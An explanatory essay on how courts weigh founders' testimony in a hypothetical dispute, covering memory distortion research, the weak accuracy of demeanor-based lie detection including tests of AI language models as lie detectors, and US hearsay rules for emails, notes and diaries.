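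The researchers also asked about public facts, such as how many planes were involved and where President Bush was at the time. People tended to correct their mistakes about these over the years, particularly when films and news coverage reminded them. But they tended to repeat their mistakes about how they had heard the news, and 43 percent of the inconsistent answers in the last survey repeated one from the survey before. Hanna's memory of the dinner is like their memories of hearing the news, because there is no film of the dinner to correct her.

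Popplewell concludes from this study that once six months have passed since an event, further delay is unlikely to make a witness's account much less accurate, so postponing a trial by another year usually does little damage to witnesses' memories. That seems right for people who have no reason to rethink what happened, but it is less safe for founders who have since fallen out. The study measured consistency with a first account rather than accuracy, since nobody knows how each person really heard the news. By contrast, an earlier study of people's memories of the O.J. Simpson verdict found little distortion after 15 months and much more after 32.

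### Questions, documents and retelling

A badly worded question can change a memory as well as an answer. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed into" instead of "hit." A week later Loftus and Palmer asked whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 32 percent of the "smashed" group remembered some, against 14 percent of the "hit" group. In Popplewell's office example, someone asks an employee to write a note of that morning's meeting "in which the other side gave their agreement." Even if the employee writes the note within the hour, they may remember the agreement only because the request mentioned it.

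Documents can have the same effect. Before Hanna signs a witness statement, her lawyer will show her the surviving emails. Reading them may bring back a real memory, just as finding lost keys can remind someone of putting them there. It may also supply details that she then takes for memories. Popplewell says that either can happen. One inaccurate document can mislead several people. If five of Joel's colleagues had read the same mistaken summary of a meeting, their agreement would be very little extra evidence that the summary was accurate.

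Witnesses also fill gaps in memory by working out what they must have done. If Joel testifies that he would never have made an open-ended promise, he is describing the kind of person he thinks he is, and he may not realize that he has no memory of the moment. This process can be automatic. In a standard laboratory test, people study a list of words such as "pillow", "sheets" and "sleep", and many later remember seeing the word "bed", which was not on the list.

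By the time of a trial, both founders will have told the story many times. Retelling helps preserve a memory, but it also preserves mistakes and makes the speaker surer of them. The story may also shift a little with each telling, until the speaker remembers the story instead of the event. Popplewell, for example, had for 40 years told an anecdote about the *Zinovia*, a ship whose owners were accused of sinking it deliberately. When he reread the law report to prepare his lecture, he found that he had some of the details wrong.

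### John Dean and the tapes

Courts can rarely compare a witness's account of a conversation with a recording the witness did not know about, but the Watergate scandal made this possible. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former White House lawyer, testified to a Senate committee about dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, and had prepared his 245-page statement by going through newspaper clippings and placing himself in the events they described. His memory seemed so good that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's account of two meetings with the transcripts.

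The earlier meeting took place on September 15, 1972, after a grand jury had charged only minor figures over the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, had kept him informed, and praised Dean for doing a good job. Dean said he replied that others deserved the credit and that the cover-up might one day unravel. None of this was in the opening of the conversation, which was the part he was describing. Nixon complimented him later for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember that phrase. Dean had also told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise", rather than warning him.

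At the other meeting, on March 21, 1973, Dean gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance, and he remembered the gist of it well. He recalled telling Nixon that there was a cancer on the presidency, and the transcript shows that he did. But he also told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president, which he had not. Haldeman joined them after about an hour, and Dean's testimony hardly mentioned the next 45 minutes. Nixon had said several times that day that he could get a million dollars for the blackmailers. Dean remembered this, and how Nixon rolled back his chair to say it to Haldeman, but he placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and the transcript of that meeting contains no such remark.

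Neisser did not think Dean was lying, partly because the real conversations were just as incriminating as the ones Dean described. There was a cover-up, and Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay for it. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, in which what seems to be a single episode represents a series of repeated ones. He also guessed that Dean, an ambitious man testifying on a historic occasion, had reconstructed more of his memories than most people would.

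This evidence comes from one witness and two conversations, but founders could easily make the same mistake. They discuss their mission over and over, and after some years Hanna could naturally remember the best version of ten conversations as what was said at the dinner. That might not matter much if the dispute were about the company's purpose. It matters a great deal for her claim that Joel's promise persuaded her to invest, because a promise he made after she sent the money cannot have done so. She could be right that he promised but wrong about the date. A vivid detail in her account would not settle the date either, as Nixon's chair shows.

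Cross-examination exposed Dean's errors less well than one might hope. When Senator Howard Baker kept asking for exact words, Dean first admitted that he had inferred Nixon's pleasure from a compliment, but later agreed that his version of the compliment was close to Nixon's own language. Neisser suspected that the questioning had made Dean more believable overall.

### What a founder used to think

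By the time Dean testified, he knew the cover-up had failed. He remembered having seen it coming and falsely remembered having warned Nixon. Founders often have to testify about their past intentions and beliefs too, including what they thought the other person had agreed to and when they first had doubts. Popplewell distrusts such testimony because people reconstruct their old opinions from their present ones and like to think they believed what they now feel they should have believed. He quotes Leggatt's remark in an earlier commercial case, *Gestmin*, that people revise memories of past beliefs "to make them more consistent with our present beliefs."

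Experiments support this. In a study published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on busing children to other districts to integrate schools. Some of the students later joined a group discussion in which a well-prepared accomplice of the researchers argued against their view, and many changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, reminding them that those answers were on record and would be checked. Students who had been in a discussion remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Students who had not been in one remembered theirs accurately, so the errors came from changing their minds rather than from the passage of time.

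Gregory Markus, a political scientist, found the same tendency outside the laboratory. A survey had asked Americans for their political views in 1973, and in 1982 it asked the same people for their current views and what they remembered of their 1973 ones. In his 1986 analysis, Markus found that on most issues their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams (2018) asked students whether spanking was an effective form of discipline, then had them read a one-sided article about it. Students whose article contradicted their views were more likely to change them, and students' recollections of their original views leaned toward their current ones.

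All of these studies are about opinions on public questions. An intention to keep a promise is more concrete, and the person may remember acting on it, so founders could remember somewhat more accurately than Markus's respondents did. But founders also have more at stake, and they have usually changed their minds about each other.

The resulting errors can also hurt the witness who makes them. Suppose Joel sincerely meant to keep the design open in 2016 and came to favor licensing in 2019. By 2024 licensing seems like good sense to him, and he testifies that he never thought the design would stay open forever. He believes this, but it is false. If the fact-finder decides that he said "always", his testimony is nearly a confession to promissory fraud. Hanna could hurt her own case too. Now that she distrusts Joel, she may wrongly remember doubting him from early on, which would help his lawyer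 argue that she sued too late.

For this reason a fact-finder should be cautious even about admissions of what a witness was thinking years earlier. Asking what the witness did at the time is more useful. If Joel turned down a licensing offer in 2017, or told a new employee that the design was permanently open, that is better evidence of his intention than anything he remembers about it in the witness box.

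### How far courts should distrust memory

Some psychologists think that warnings about memory have gone too far. In *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory*, Brewin, Andrews and Mickes (2020) say that three claims rest on weak evidence: that people's confidence in a memory has little to do with its accuracy, that researchers can easily implant false memories of childhood events, and that the public naively thinks memory works like a video camera. They defend an older consensus that memory is "malleable, but essentially reliable." Popplewell cites Brewin's work with approval and doesn't fully agree with Leggatt's advice in *Gestmin* that commercial judges should place little if any reliance on recollections of conversations. Mills & Reeve list several English judgments from 2024 and 2025 that draw on Popplewell's lecture.

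On the other side, *What science tells us about false and repressed memories* (2020) reports that about 30 percent of people tested in false-memory experiments came to remember events in their own lives that had not happened. Even if this figure is right, it is not very informative about Hanna, because nobody is suggesting that she invented the dinner. The question is whether Joel said "always" or something weaker, and the research on memory for conversations and past opinions is closer to that question.

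The argument about confidence is more relevant, because jurors may well believe a confident witness. Hirst and colleagues found almost no relationship between confidence and consistency after ten years, which seems to contradict Brewin and colleagues. The findings are largely compatible if confidence is informative early on and becomes less so with later questioning and retelling. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), John Wixted, Laura Mickes and Ronald Fisher compare eyewitness memory to DNA evidence, which is reliable if it is uncontaminated and properly tested. In a reply, *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), Kimberley Wade, Robert Nash and Stephen Lindsay agree that psychologists have understated how reliable eyewitnesses are, but warn against overstating it. Nobody knows how often real interviews fall short of good practice, and witnesses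 may pick up misleading information before they are interviewed.

Both camps accept that memory can be accurate and that outside influences can corrupt it. They disagree about how often real witnesses come to court with uncorrupted memories. In a founding dispute, few probably do, because the witnesses have read one another's emails, heard the accusations and told their own side for years. This is a reason to find out what has happened to a founder's memory since the event, but not a reason to ignore that memory. If Joel did make a promise and neither he nor Hanna wrote it down, her memory may be the only evidence of it.

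### Getting a reliable account

Popplewell explains that witnesses are most accurate when they tell the story in their own way, and most complete when someone then asks about details. Hanna's lawyer should therefore begin with "Tell me about that evening," not "When did Joel promise to keep the design open?" Specific questions can come later, and the lawyer should record which details the witness gave only in reply to them.

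People are bad at keeping that kind of record from memory or by hand. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a study of experienced investigators who interviewed children about possible abuse and were supposed to take verbatim notes. The notes left out 57 percent of the investigators' own remarks, so a reader could not tell how often a child was answering a prompt. An audio recording avoids this problem.

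In England, Practice Direction 57AC has set rules since 2021 for witness statements in Business and Property Courts trials. A statement must contain the witness's own recollection, in their own words as far as possible, without argument or commentary on documents. It must list the documents the witness looked at while preparing it. On important disputed points, the witness should also say how well they remember them and whether documents have refreshed their memory. The witness and the lawyer must both certify that they have followed the rules. According to Mills & Reeve, a court can strike out a statement that breaks them, order a new one or make the offending side pay costs. In a 2021 case the judge ordered redrafting.

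The list of documents is probably the most useful part, because it lets the other side ask whether the witness had the memory before reading the email. But Popplewell points out that by the time the rules apply, a witness has often already given an account to colleagues, or to lawyers advising on whether to sue. Hanna may have been repeating a mistake for months by then, and she will put it in her statement in her own words and in good faith.

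A cross-examiner who thinks Hanna is honest but mistaken can ask about the history of her memory. Popplewell thinks this is more likely to work with most witnesses than attacking their truthfulness. The questions below follow from the research.

| Question for Hanna | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Whom did you first tell about the promise, when, and in what words? | An account from the first weeks comes before most of the forgetting and all of the quarrel |
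| Are those Joel's words, or is that what you understood him to mean? | People mistake their own inferences for things that someone said |
| How do you know that he said it at that dinner and not on another occasion? | Dean moved a real remark to the wrong meeting |
| Had you read his email again before you remembered this? | A document can supply the memory that it appears to confirm |
| What do you remember saying yourself? | People usually recall their own side of a conversation better, so a blank there is a warning sign |
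| Do you remember thinking that in 2016, or do you think you must have? | It gives an honest witness the chance to separate memory from deduction |

A true memory can fail any of these tests. Hanna may have told nobody because she trusted Joel, and she may remember his side of the conversation better than her own because his answer was what she had come to hear. But changes between her accounts deserve attention. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that when people recall the same event more than once, the details that come and go are more likely to be wrong, and that people whose accounts vary more are less accurate even on the details they repeat every time. The questioner should also accept "I don't remember" as an answer. When Baker kept pressing Dean for exact words, Dean eventually gave him some that were wrong.

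## Testing whether a witness is lying

Honest error may explain most of the difference between Hanna's account and Joel's, but one of them could be lying. Joel could lose his company's most valuable contract if the fact-finder decides that he never meant his promise, and Hanna's claim is worth far more if he said "always" than if he said something vaguer. The fact-finder will watch each of them answer questions for hours or days, and judges have long assumed that this helps reveal lies.

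### Why courts want to see the witness

A witness's manner while testifying is one of eight factors on the Ninth Circuit's credibility list, and the model instruction contains no guidance on how much it should count. Jurors who decide that a witness deliberately lied about something important may disregard everything else that witness said. If Joel looks shifty when he describes the dinner and jurors conclude that he is lying, they may reject his account of the 2019 email too.

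Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's decision about which witness to believe. The leading American authority is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation program, but the job went to a man. After hearing the selection committee testify, the trial judge found that they had rejected her because she was a woman. A federal appeals court reviewed the record and disagreed, but the US Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. Appeal judges may set aside a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous. The Supreme Court told them to be especially reluctant when the finding depends on which witness to believe, because only the trial judge is aware of the "variations in demeanor and tone of voice" that affect whether a listener believes what is said.

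The Court still allowed appeal courts to find clear error if documents contradict the witness, or if the story is too implausible for a reasonable person to accept. The justices also gave two reasons for deference that would hold even if watching a witness were useless for detecting lies. Trial judges get better at finding facts with practice, and having appeal judges repeat the work would take a great deal of effort and add little accuracy.

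### How often people are right

In the usual experiment, researchers instruct some people to lie or tell the truth, and observers judge which they are doing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents reporting such experiments, in which 24,483 observers judged 4,435 speakers. Typically, 41 observers each judged 16 statements, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. Half the statements were usually lies, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The observers were right 54 percent of the time.

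In the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed, observers correctly recognized 61 percent of the truthful statements but only 47 percent of the lies. The gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false. Fewer than one group of observers in seven averaged above 60 percent accuracy, and the best group averaged 73 percent. The extreme scores came mostly from small experiments, and Bond and DePaulo attributed them to chance.

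Professional experience made little difference. The data include 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals did no better. Across all the experiments they scored 54.5 percent, against 53.3 percent for everyone else, and most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the experiments. The professionals were a little more suspicious, calling fewer statements true. These figures combine judges with people in very different occupations, so judges alone might do somewhat better or worse, but nothing here suggests that they are unusually good at detecting lies.

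Experiments suggest that an appeal judge who reads a transcript is at no clear disadvantage in telling lies from truth compared with a judge who saw the witness testify. Observers who watched silent video were right 50.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 53 percent for sound alone and 54 percent for sound and picture together. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who had both sound and picture.

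Amy-May Leach and colleagues tested the importance of the face more directly in 2016, after judges in several countries had refused to let Muslim women testify in a face veil. The researchers had women lie or tell the truth with their faces covered, with only their hair covered, or with no veil. In the first study, 232 people in Canada were better at picking out the liars among the veiled women than among the unveiled ones. A second study, with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, partly replicated this. A likely reason is that people who can see less of a face pay more attention to the words.

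### Weak signs, not bad observers

People are bad at spotting lies, perhaps because they look for the wrong signs or because liars don't give off strong ones. In a survey of people in 58 countries about how to spot a liar, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51. Avoiding eye contact is a poor sign of lying, and for years many psychologists blamed false beliefs like this one for people's low accuracy.

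*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares the behavior that makes people look dishonest with the behavior that accompanies real lies. It uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A positive correlation means the behavior goes with lying, or with looking like a liar.

| Behavior | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
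| Avoiding the listener's gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Telling a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Giving many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |

Observers mostly look for the right signs of lying. They are suspicious of vague and implausible stories, which are slightly more likely to be lies. Across 57 kinds of behavior, the signs people relied on resembled the real signs fairly well (a correlation of 0.59). But the behaviors had an average correlation of 0.25 with being judged a liar and only 0.09 with actually lying.

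Hartwig and Bond then split accuracy into three parts, using a method called the lens model. They multiplied together how well behavior predicts lying, how well behavior predicts observers' judgments, and how closely the two sets of predictions match:

0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The usual correlation between people's judgments and the truth is 0.21. Observers already score 0.93 out of 1 for how well they choose which signs of lying to rely on, so choosing perfectly would raise accuracy only to about 0.23. The signs themselves are much less informative than those in other fields where researchers have used this method, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.80. With signs as good as in those fields, the same observers would reach about 0.47. The 0.93 depends on an assumption about how errors are related, and Hartwig and Bond calculate that it could be as low as 0.73. Even then, weak signs would remain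 the main limit on accuracy.

A witness's voice is also a weak guide to whether they are lying. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarizes a review in which the psychologists Sporer and Schwandt examined nine features of speech across 41 studies, including speed, pauses and errors. Only two were reliably related to lying. Liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch and took slightly longer to begin an answer. The pitch difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a listener who measured pitch perfectly and used nothing else would be right about 55 percent of the time.

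Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, criticizes the lens model for treating signs as independent of one another. He thinks people respond to an overall impression, such as confidence or friendliness, and that this predictably misleads them because many people give an impression that doesn't match their honesty. For example, an honest autistic witness may seem deceptive. Levine says he has no visual memory, so he could not truthfully describe something he had seen in visual detail.

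A founder who has spent years persuading investors is especially likely to seem competent and sure of the story. That makes people believe the story, but it has almost nothing to do with whether it is true. A careful witness who says "I think so, but it was eight years ago" gives the kind of answer memory researchers would like to hear, but sounds more like a liar.

### What a judgment of "lying" is worth

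A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true. Here the claim is that the witness is lying, and the evidence is an observer's opinion that he is. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, observers identify 47 percent of liars and correctly believe 61 percent of honest speakers, so they wrongly judge the other 39 percent to be lying. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2.

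Suppose that 20 percent of witnesses lie about the point in dispute. Nobody knows the real figure, but Popplewell and Bingham both thought that lying was uncommon in commercial cases. An observer who watched 1,000 such witnesses would sort them roughly like this:

| | Observer thinks "lying" | Observer thinks "truthful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness is lying | 94 | 106 | 200 |
| Witness is honest | 312 | 488 | 800 |
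| Total | 406 | 594 | 1,000 |

Of the 406 witnesses the observer judges to be lying, 94 are lying, or about 23 percent. Of the 594 the observer judges to be truthful, 106 are lying, or about 18 percent. So a fact-finder who starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Joel is lying should raise that to about 23 percent if he seems to be lying, and lower it to about 18 percent if he seems truthful.

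The civil standard is more likely than not, so an impression this weak could change the result only if the other evidence had already put the chance of a lie above about 45 percent. Jurors can also easily count the impression twice. A juror who disliked Joel's manner on Monday and again on Tuesday has probably noticed the same thing both times, so the second impression adds little new evidence.

### Are the experiments too unlike a trial?

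Most speakers in these experiments were students who lied on instruction and had little to lose. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, argue that these conditions hide the signs of serious lies. They cite an analysis in which tension and vocal pitch distinguished liars from honest speakers when the speakers had a strong reason to want to be believed, but not when they had little reason.

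Bond and DePaulo's data give this some support. In experiments that varied the speaker's motivation, observers did slightly better with motivated speakers. Across all the studies, though, accuracy was 53.9 percent for motivated speakers and 53.4 percent for the rest. Honest people also want to be believed, and this can make them look less honest. On silent video, observers believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers and 47 percent of motivated ones, whether or not they were lying. Matsumoto himself found in two staged-crime experiments that truth tellers became more emotional as well. Both witnesses in Hanna's case have a great deal to lose, so nerves will be weak evidence against either.

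A second complaint about the experiments is that nobody cross-examines the speakers. In some experiments, however, one person talked with the speaker while another only watched. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between the two, although the person in the conversation was more inclined to believe the speaker. Some other differences between a trial and a laboratory make lies easier to detect at trial, and others make them harder. People judge speakers more accurately if they have seen them before (56 percent against 52), and a trial gives a fact-finder days to get used to a witness. But unprepared lies are easier to detect than prepared ones, and witnesses prepare for weeks. The experiments leave out a cross-examiner who has read the file. Such a lawyer may well expose a lie, but would do it by contradicting what the witness says, which a reader of the transcript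 could see just as well as someone in the room.

The usual split of half lies and half truths in experiments is also unrealistic. Levine's truth-default theory holds that most communication is honest and that people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it. Levine reports that in his own research people have always judged more than half of messages honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, focusing on truth bias and the equal split.

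Observers are right more often when more of the statements they judge are honest. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports this result from three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, both for observers who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. In the example of 1,000 witnesses, the observer would be right 58 percent of the time, because most witnesses are honest and the observer tends to believe people. An observer who believed everyone without listening would be right 80 percent of the time. Having more honest witnesses raises accuracy but doesn't make the observer's suspicion more informative, and the likelihood ratio is still 1.2. Being more suspicious doesn't fix this either, since across experiments the groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths.

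Matsumoto and Wilson's strongest argument is that liars give themselves away through combinations of signs in the face, voice and body. The best-known review of signs of deception, published by DePaulo and colleagues in 2003, examined each sign separately. Of the 50 signs that researchers had studied at least six times, only 14 were reliably related to lying. Matsumoto and Wilson point to a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, in which combinations of signs identified lies with nearly 68 percent accuracy.

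That is a real improvement, but the 68 percent comes from statistical models that used measurements of behavior, not from people watching a witness. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge that models with many signs can fit one set of speakers well and then do worse on another. They also note that the 2014 analysis found no effect of setting, which does not fit well with their argument about stakes. Both are affiliated with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading behavior. If jurors could match the models' 68 percent accuracy, for lies and truths alike, a judgment that a witness was lying would raise a 20 percent suspicion to about 35 percent.

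### Checking what the witness says

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Most said that it took days, weeks or months, and that they learned the truth from physical evidence or from someone else.

Levine therefore advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, investigate before the interview, ask open questions, and compare the answers with what is already known. Leggatt did something similar when he accepted Blue's £15 million figure. He relied on the fragments that the bankers remembered and on simple arithmetic, and did not need to judge Blue's demeanor.

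Levine recommends a technique called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer holds back what he or she knows until the other person has committed to an account. Hartwig and three colleagues tested it in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique told liars from truth tellers 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the others. Liars interviewed by the trained group contradicted the evidence more often because they did not know what it was.

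Suppose Hanna's lawyer has Joel's message to his brother, with the line "We sell the day it works." If the lawyer starts by reading it out, Joel can think of an explanation that fits, such as that he was showing off. A better plan is to ask Joel what he expected in 2016 to happen to the design, then whether he had considered selling it, then whether he had discussed selling it with anyone, and to show him the message only after he has answered. If Joel was just showing off, he may well remember that and say so before he sees the message, but if he is hiding a plan to sell, he has a strong reason to deny it existed.

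This technique is harder to use in a lawsuit. The two sides exchange documents before trial, so Joel will probably have read the message long before he testifies. The technique therefore works best in an early letter or deposition, if he has not yet seen the evidence. Joel may also have honestly forgotten a message from eight years ago, whereas the trainees were asking about something recent. If he denies having considered a sale, the message is good evidence that he is wrong, but the fact-finder still has to decide whether he is lying.

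Interviewers can also ask for details that someone could check. This method, called the verifiability approach, is based on the idea that honest people offer such details because they want others to confirm their story, while liars avoid them. If Joel says that he asked a lawyer about an open license in the spring of 2016, Hanna's side can look for the lawyer's bill. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting checkable details without checking them is only about 60 percent accurate. The count is also less useful for old events, because honest people forget details. Finding the bill, or finding that no such lawyer existed, would be much better evidence than the count.

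Loconte and colleagues also report that trained coders who score a statement for features such as sensory detail reach about 70 percent accuracy. They put accuracy at 71 percent for interviewers who make lying mentally harder, for instance by asking for the story in reverse order, against 56 percent for ordinary interviews. Researchers often tested these methods on small samples, and on the same statements they had used to develop them, so the figures are probably too high. In *I Told You So!* (2026), people with more accurate beliefs about which verbal signs distinguish truth from lies rated truthful statements as more credible, but were no better at recognizing lies.

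These methods all work better for questions about events than for questions about intentions. *Assessing lying about opinions* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to examining a person's state of mind. The interviewer asks for the person's opinion and the reasons for it, then asks them to argue the other side. Liars give their real view in the second answer rather than the first, so noticeably better reasons in the second would be suspicious. A lawyer could ask Joel to argue for open designs and then against them. But his answers would at best reveal what he thinks now, and the dispute is about what he thought in 2016.

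The table applies the earlier arithmetic to each method, again starting from a 20 percent chance that the witness is lying. Except in the first row, each method is assumed to be equally accurate with lies and truths.

| Method | Accuracy in experiments | Chance that a witness judged "lying" is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and listening | 54 percent | 23 percent |
| Counting checkable details | 60 percent | 27 percent |
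| Statistical models of combined behavior | 68 percent | 35 percent |
| Trained coding of statements | 70 percent | 37 percent |
| Interviews that make lying harder | 71 percent | 38 percent |
| Automated analysis of text | 74 percent | 42 percent |
| Holding back evidence, after training | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Only the last method makes it more likely than not that the witness is lying, and its figure comes from one experiment with 82 interviews.

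### AI models as lie detectors

The 74 percent for automated text analysis is the average that Loconte and colleagues calculated from 3,653 computer models in a review of 25 years of research. It would be the best result of any method that uses only the words, but accuracy would probably be lower in a courtroom. Only 36 of the 289 reports they reviewed used fully verifiable statements. Fake reviews were the most common subject, and the most widely used collection took its genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid online workers. A program trained on it may have learned to distinguish the two groups of writers instead of truth and lies. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on new data, and earlier studies found that a model trained on one kind of lie could do no better than chance on another.

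Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did slightly worse in this review than older and simpler statistical models. Researchers had mostly asked them for a judgment without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover newer systems.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, trial testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, both with and without passages from the researchers' publications. The models were right in 54.6 percent of the 39,200 judgments, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to accuracy.

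The choice of theory changed how often the models judged statements truthful. They did so for 88 percent of statements under truth-default theory but only 32 percent under the verifiability approach, although half of the statements in each collection were true. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding without good evidence, but did not give them better evidence. They do not think AI lie detection is ready for forensic use.

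*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) compared how well language models detect lies in three collections of statements. Accuracy reached nearly 80 percent on recordings of real trials but was only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. However, researchers usually have no independent way of knowing who lied at a real trial. Loconte and colleagues give trial transcripts as an example of data in which researchers infer the lies from the court's decision. A score of 80 percent against such labels measures how often a model agrees with the court, including when the court was wrong.

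Giving a human judge an accurate lie-detection model might not help either. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made a good model less accurate by adjusting its answers, and others in which people relied on a model too much. Bond and DePaulo noted in 2006 that American courts kept lie-detection technology and deception experts away from jurors.

Markowitz and Levine did not test the strongest models of 2026, and their text-only statements left out tone of voice. A more capable model might find signs of lying in a witness's words that people and earlier models have missed, but Hartwig and Bond's work suggests there is little to find. The models in these tests also had nothing to compare a statement with. A model with access to ten years of a company's email could check Joel's testimony against it, as a good cross-examiner would. Accuracy at judging isolated statements is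 a poor guide to how well that would work.

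## Admitting and reading emails, notes and diaries

Checking Joel's testimony against his old emails helps only if the fact-finder is allowed to see the emails and reads them correctly. Admissibility is mostly an issue in American courts. English civil courts have generally admitted out-of-court statements since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, and the judge decides how much weight to give them. Arbitrators usually do the same.

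### How private words get in

Under the federal definition, which the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reprints, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Written statements count, so a diary entry can be hearsay even if its author is in the courtroom. American courts exclude hearsay unless a rule lets it in. A note by the drafters of the federal rules, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), names perception, memory and narration as the things to consider in evaluating testimony. A lawyer can question a witness about all three, which is not possible with a diary.

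Whether a court admits a document depends largely on why a party offers it. If Joel's lawyer offers the 2019 email about licensing only to show that Hanna was warned, it is not hearsay, because she received the warning whether or not it was accurate. The words of a promise are not hearsay either, since what matters is that Joel spoke them, so Hanna can testify about what he said at the table.

The most powerful rule in a founding dispute is Rule 801(d)(2), which lets a party use an opponent's own statements against him. According to a teaching text from Indiana University, the opponent need not testify, and the rule also covers statements he adopted or that the court attributes to him through an agent. The words need not have looked harmful when he wrote them. An employee's statement about his or her work, made while employed by a company, counts as the company's own. Since December 2024,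 a statement can also be used against a party whose liability derives directly from the person who made it, which could matter when a new company takes over an old one's obligations.

Either side can use Rule 803(3), which covers a statement of the writer's "then-existing state of mind (such as motive, intent, or plan)", as reprinted in H2O's *803(3)*. The writer could still be lying, but the treatise chapter *§ 33.06 Present Mental Condition* gives reasons for trusting such statements: the writer has nothing to remember, is unlikely to misperceive his or her own thoughts, and is often more reliable when writing than at trial.

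The leading case is *Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Hillmon* (1892). In 1879 a man died of a gunshot at a camp in Kansas. Sallie Hillmon said he was her husband John and claimed on John's life insurance. The insurers said the dead man was Frederick Walters and that Hillmon was alive. They had letters in which Walters told his sister and his fiancée that he was about to leave Wichita with a man named Hillmon. The trial judge excluded the letters, but the US Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen them, because a man who intends to make a journey is more likely to have made it.

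The letters were also used as evidence of what Hillmon did, which is controversial. Feinberg Alban's *Statements of Intent* (2012), a law firm's short account, describes Rule 803(3) as limiting such evidence to the writer's own future conduct. That limit comes from a congressional committee's report rather than the text of the rule, and federal courts have disagreed about whether to apply it. If Joel wrote to an investor in 2017 that "Hanna and I are going to license this", the email would be good evidence of his plan, but Hanna would have strong grounds to object to its use as evidence of hers.

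The state-of-mind exception to the hearsay rule does not cover a statement of memory offered to prove the thing remembered, unless the statement concerns the speaker's will. *Dead Men Tell Tales* (1985), a law review article about the Hillmon case, explains that every memory is in a sense a present state of mind, so without this limit the hearsay rule would disappear.

Two more rules can help with old records. Under Rule 803(5), a witness who once knew something but can no longer testify about it fully and accurately may have an earlier record read aloud to the jury. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh, and it must accurately reflect what the witness knew. Only the other side can make it an exhibit. Rule 803(6) covers records that a business made at or near the time as part of its regular practice, unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy.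 Board minutes often qualify, but a founder's private notebook usually does not, nor does a report that a company prepares with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railroad's interview with a train driver after a crash because the interview was mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains.

### Why a diary helps the other side more

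Suppose Joel kept a diary. The table shows what would usually happen in an American court to three possible entries.

| Joel's diary entry | If Hanna offers it | If Joel offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Night of the dinner: "I mean to keep this open for good." | Admissible as her opponent's statement | Admissible under 803(3) to show his intention that night |
| Night of the dinner: "Told Hanna it was open for now. She agreed." | Admissible | Usually inadmissible, because it is a memory offered to prove what happened |
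| A year later: "I never meant it to be permanent." | Admissible | Inadmissible, because it concerns a past state of mind |

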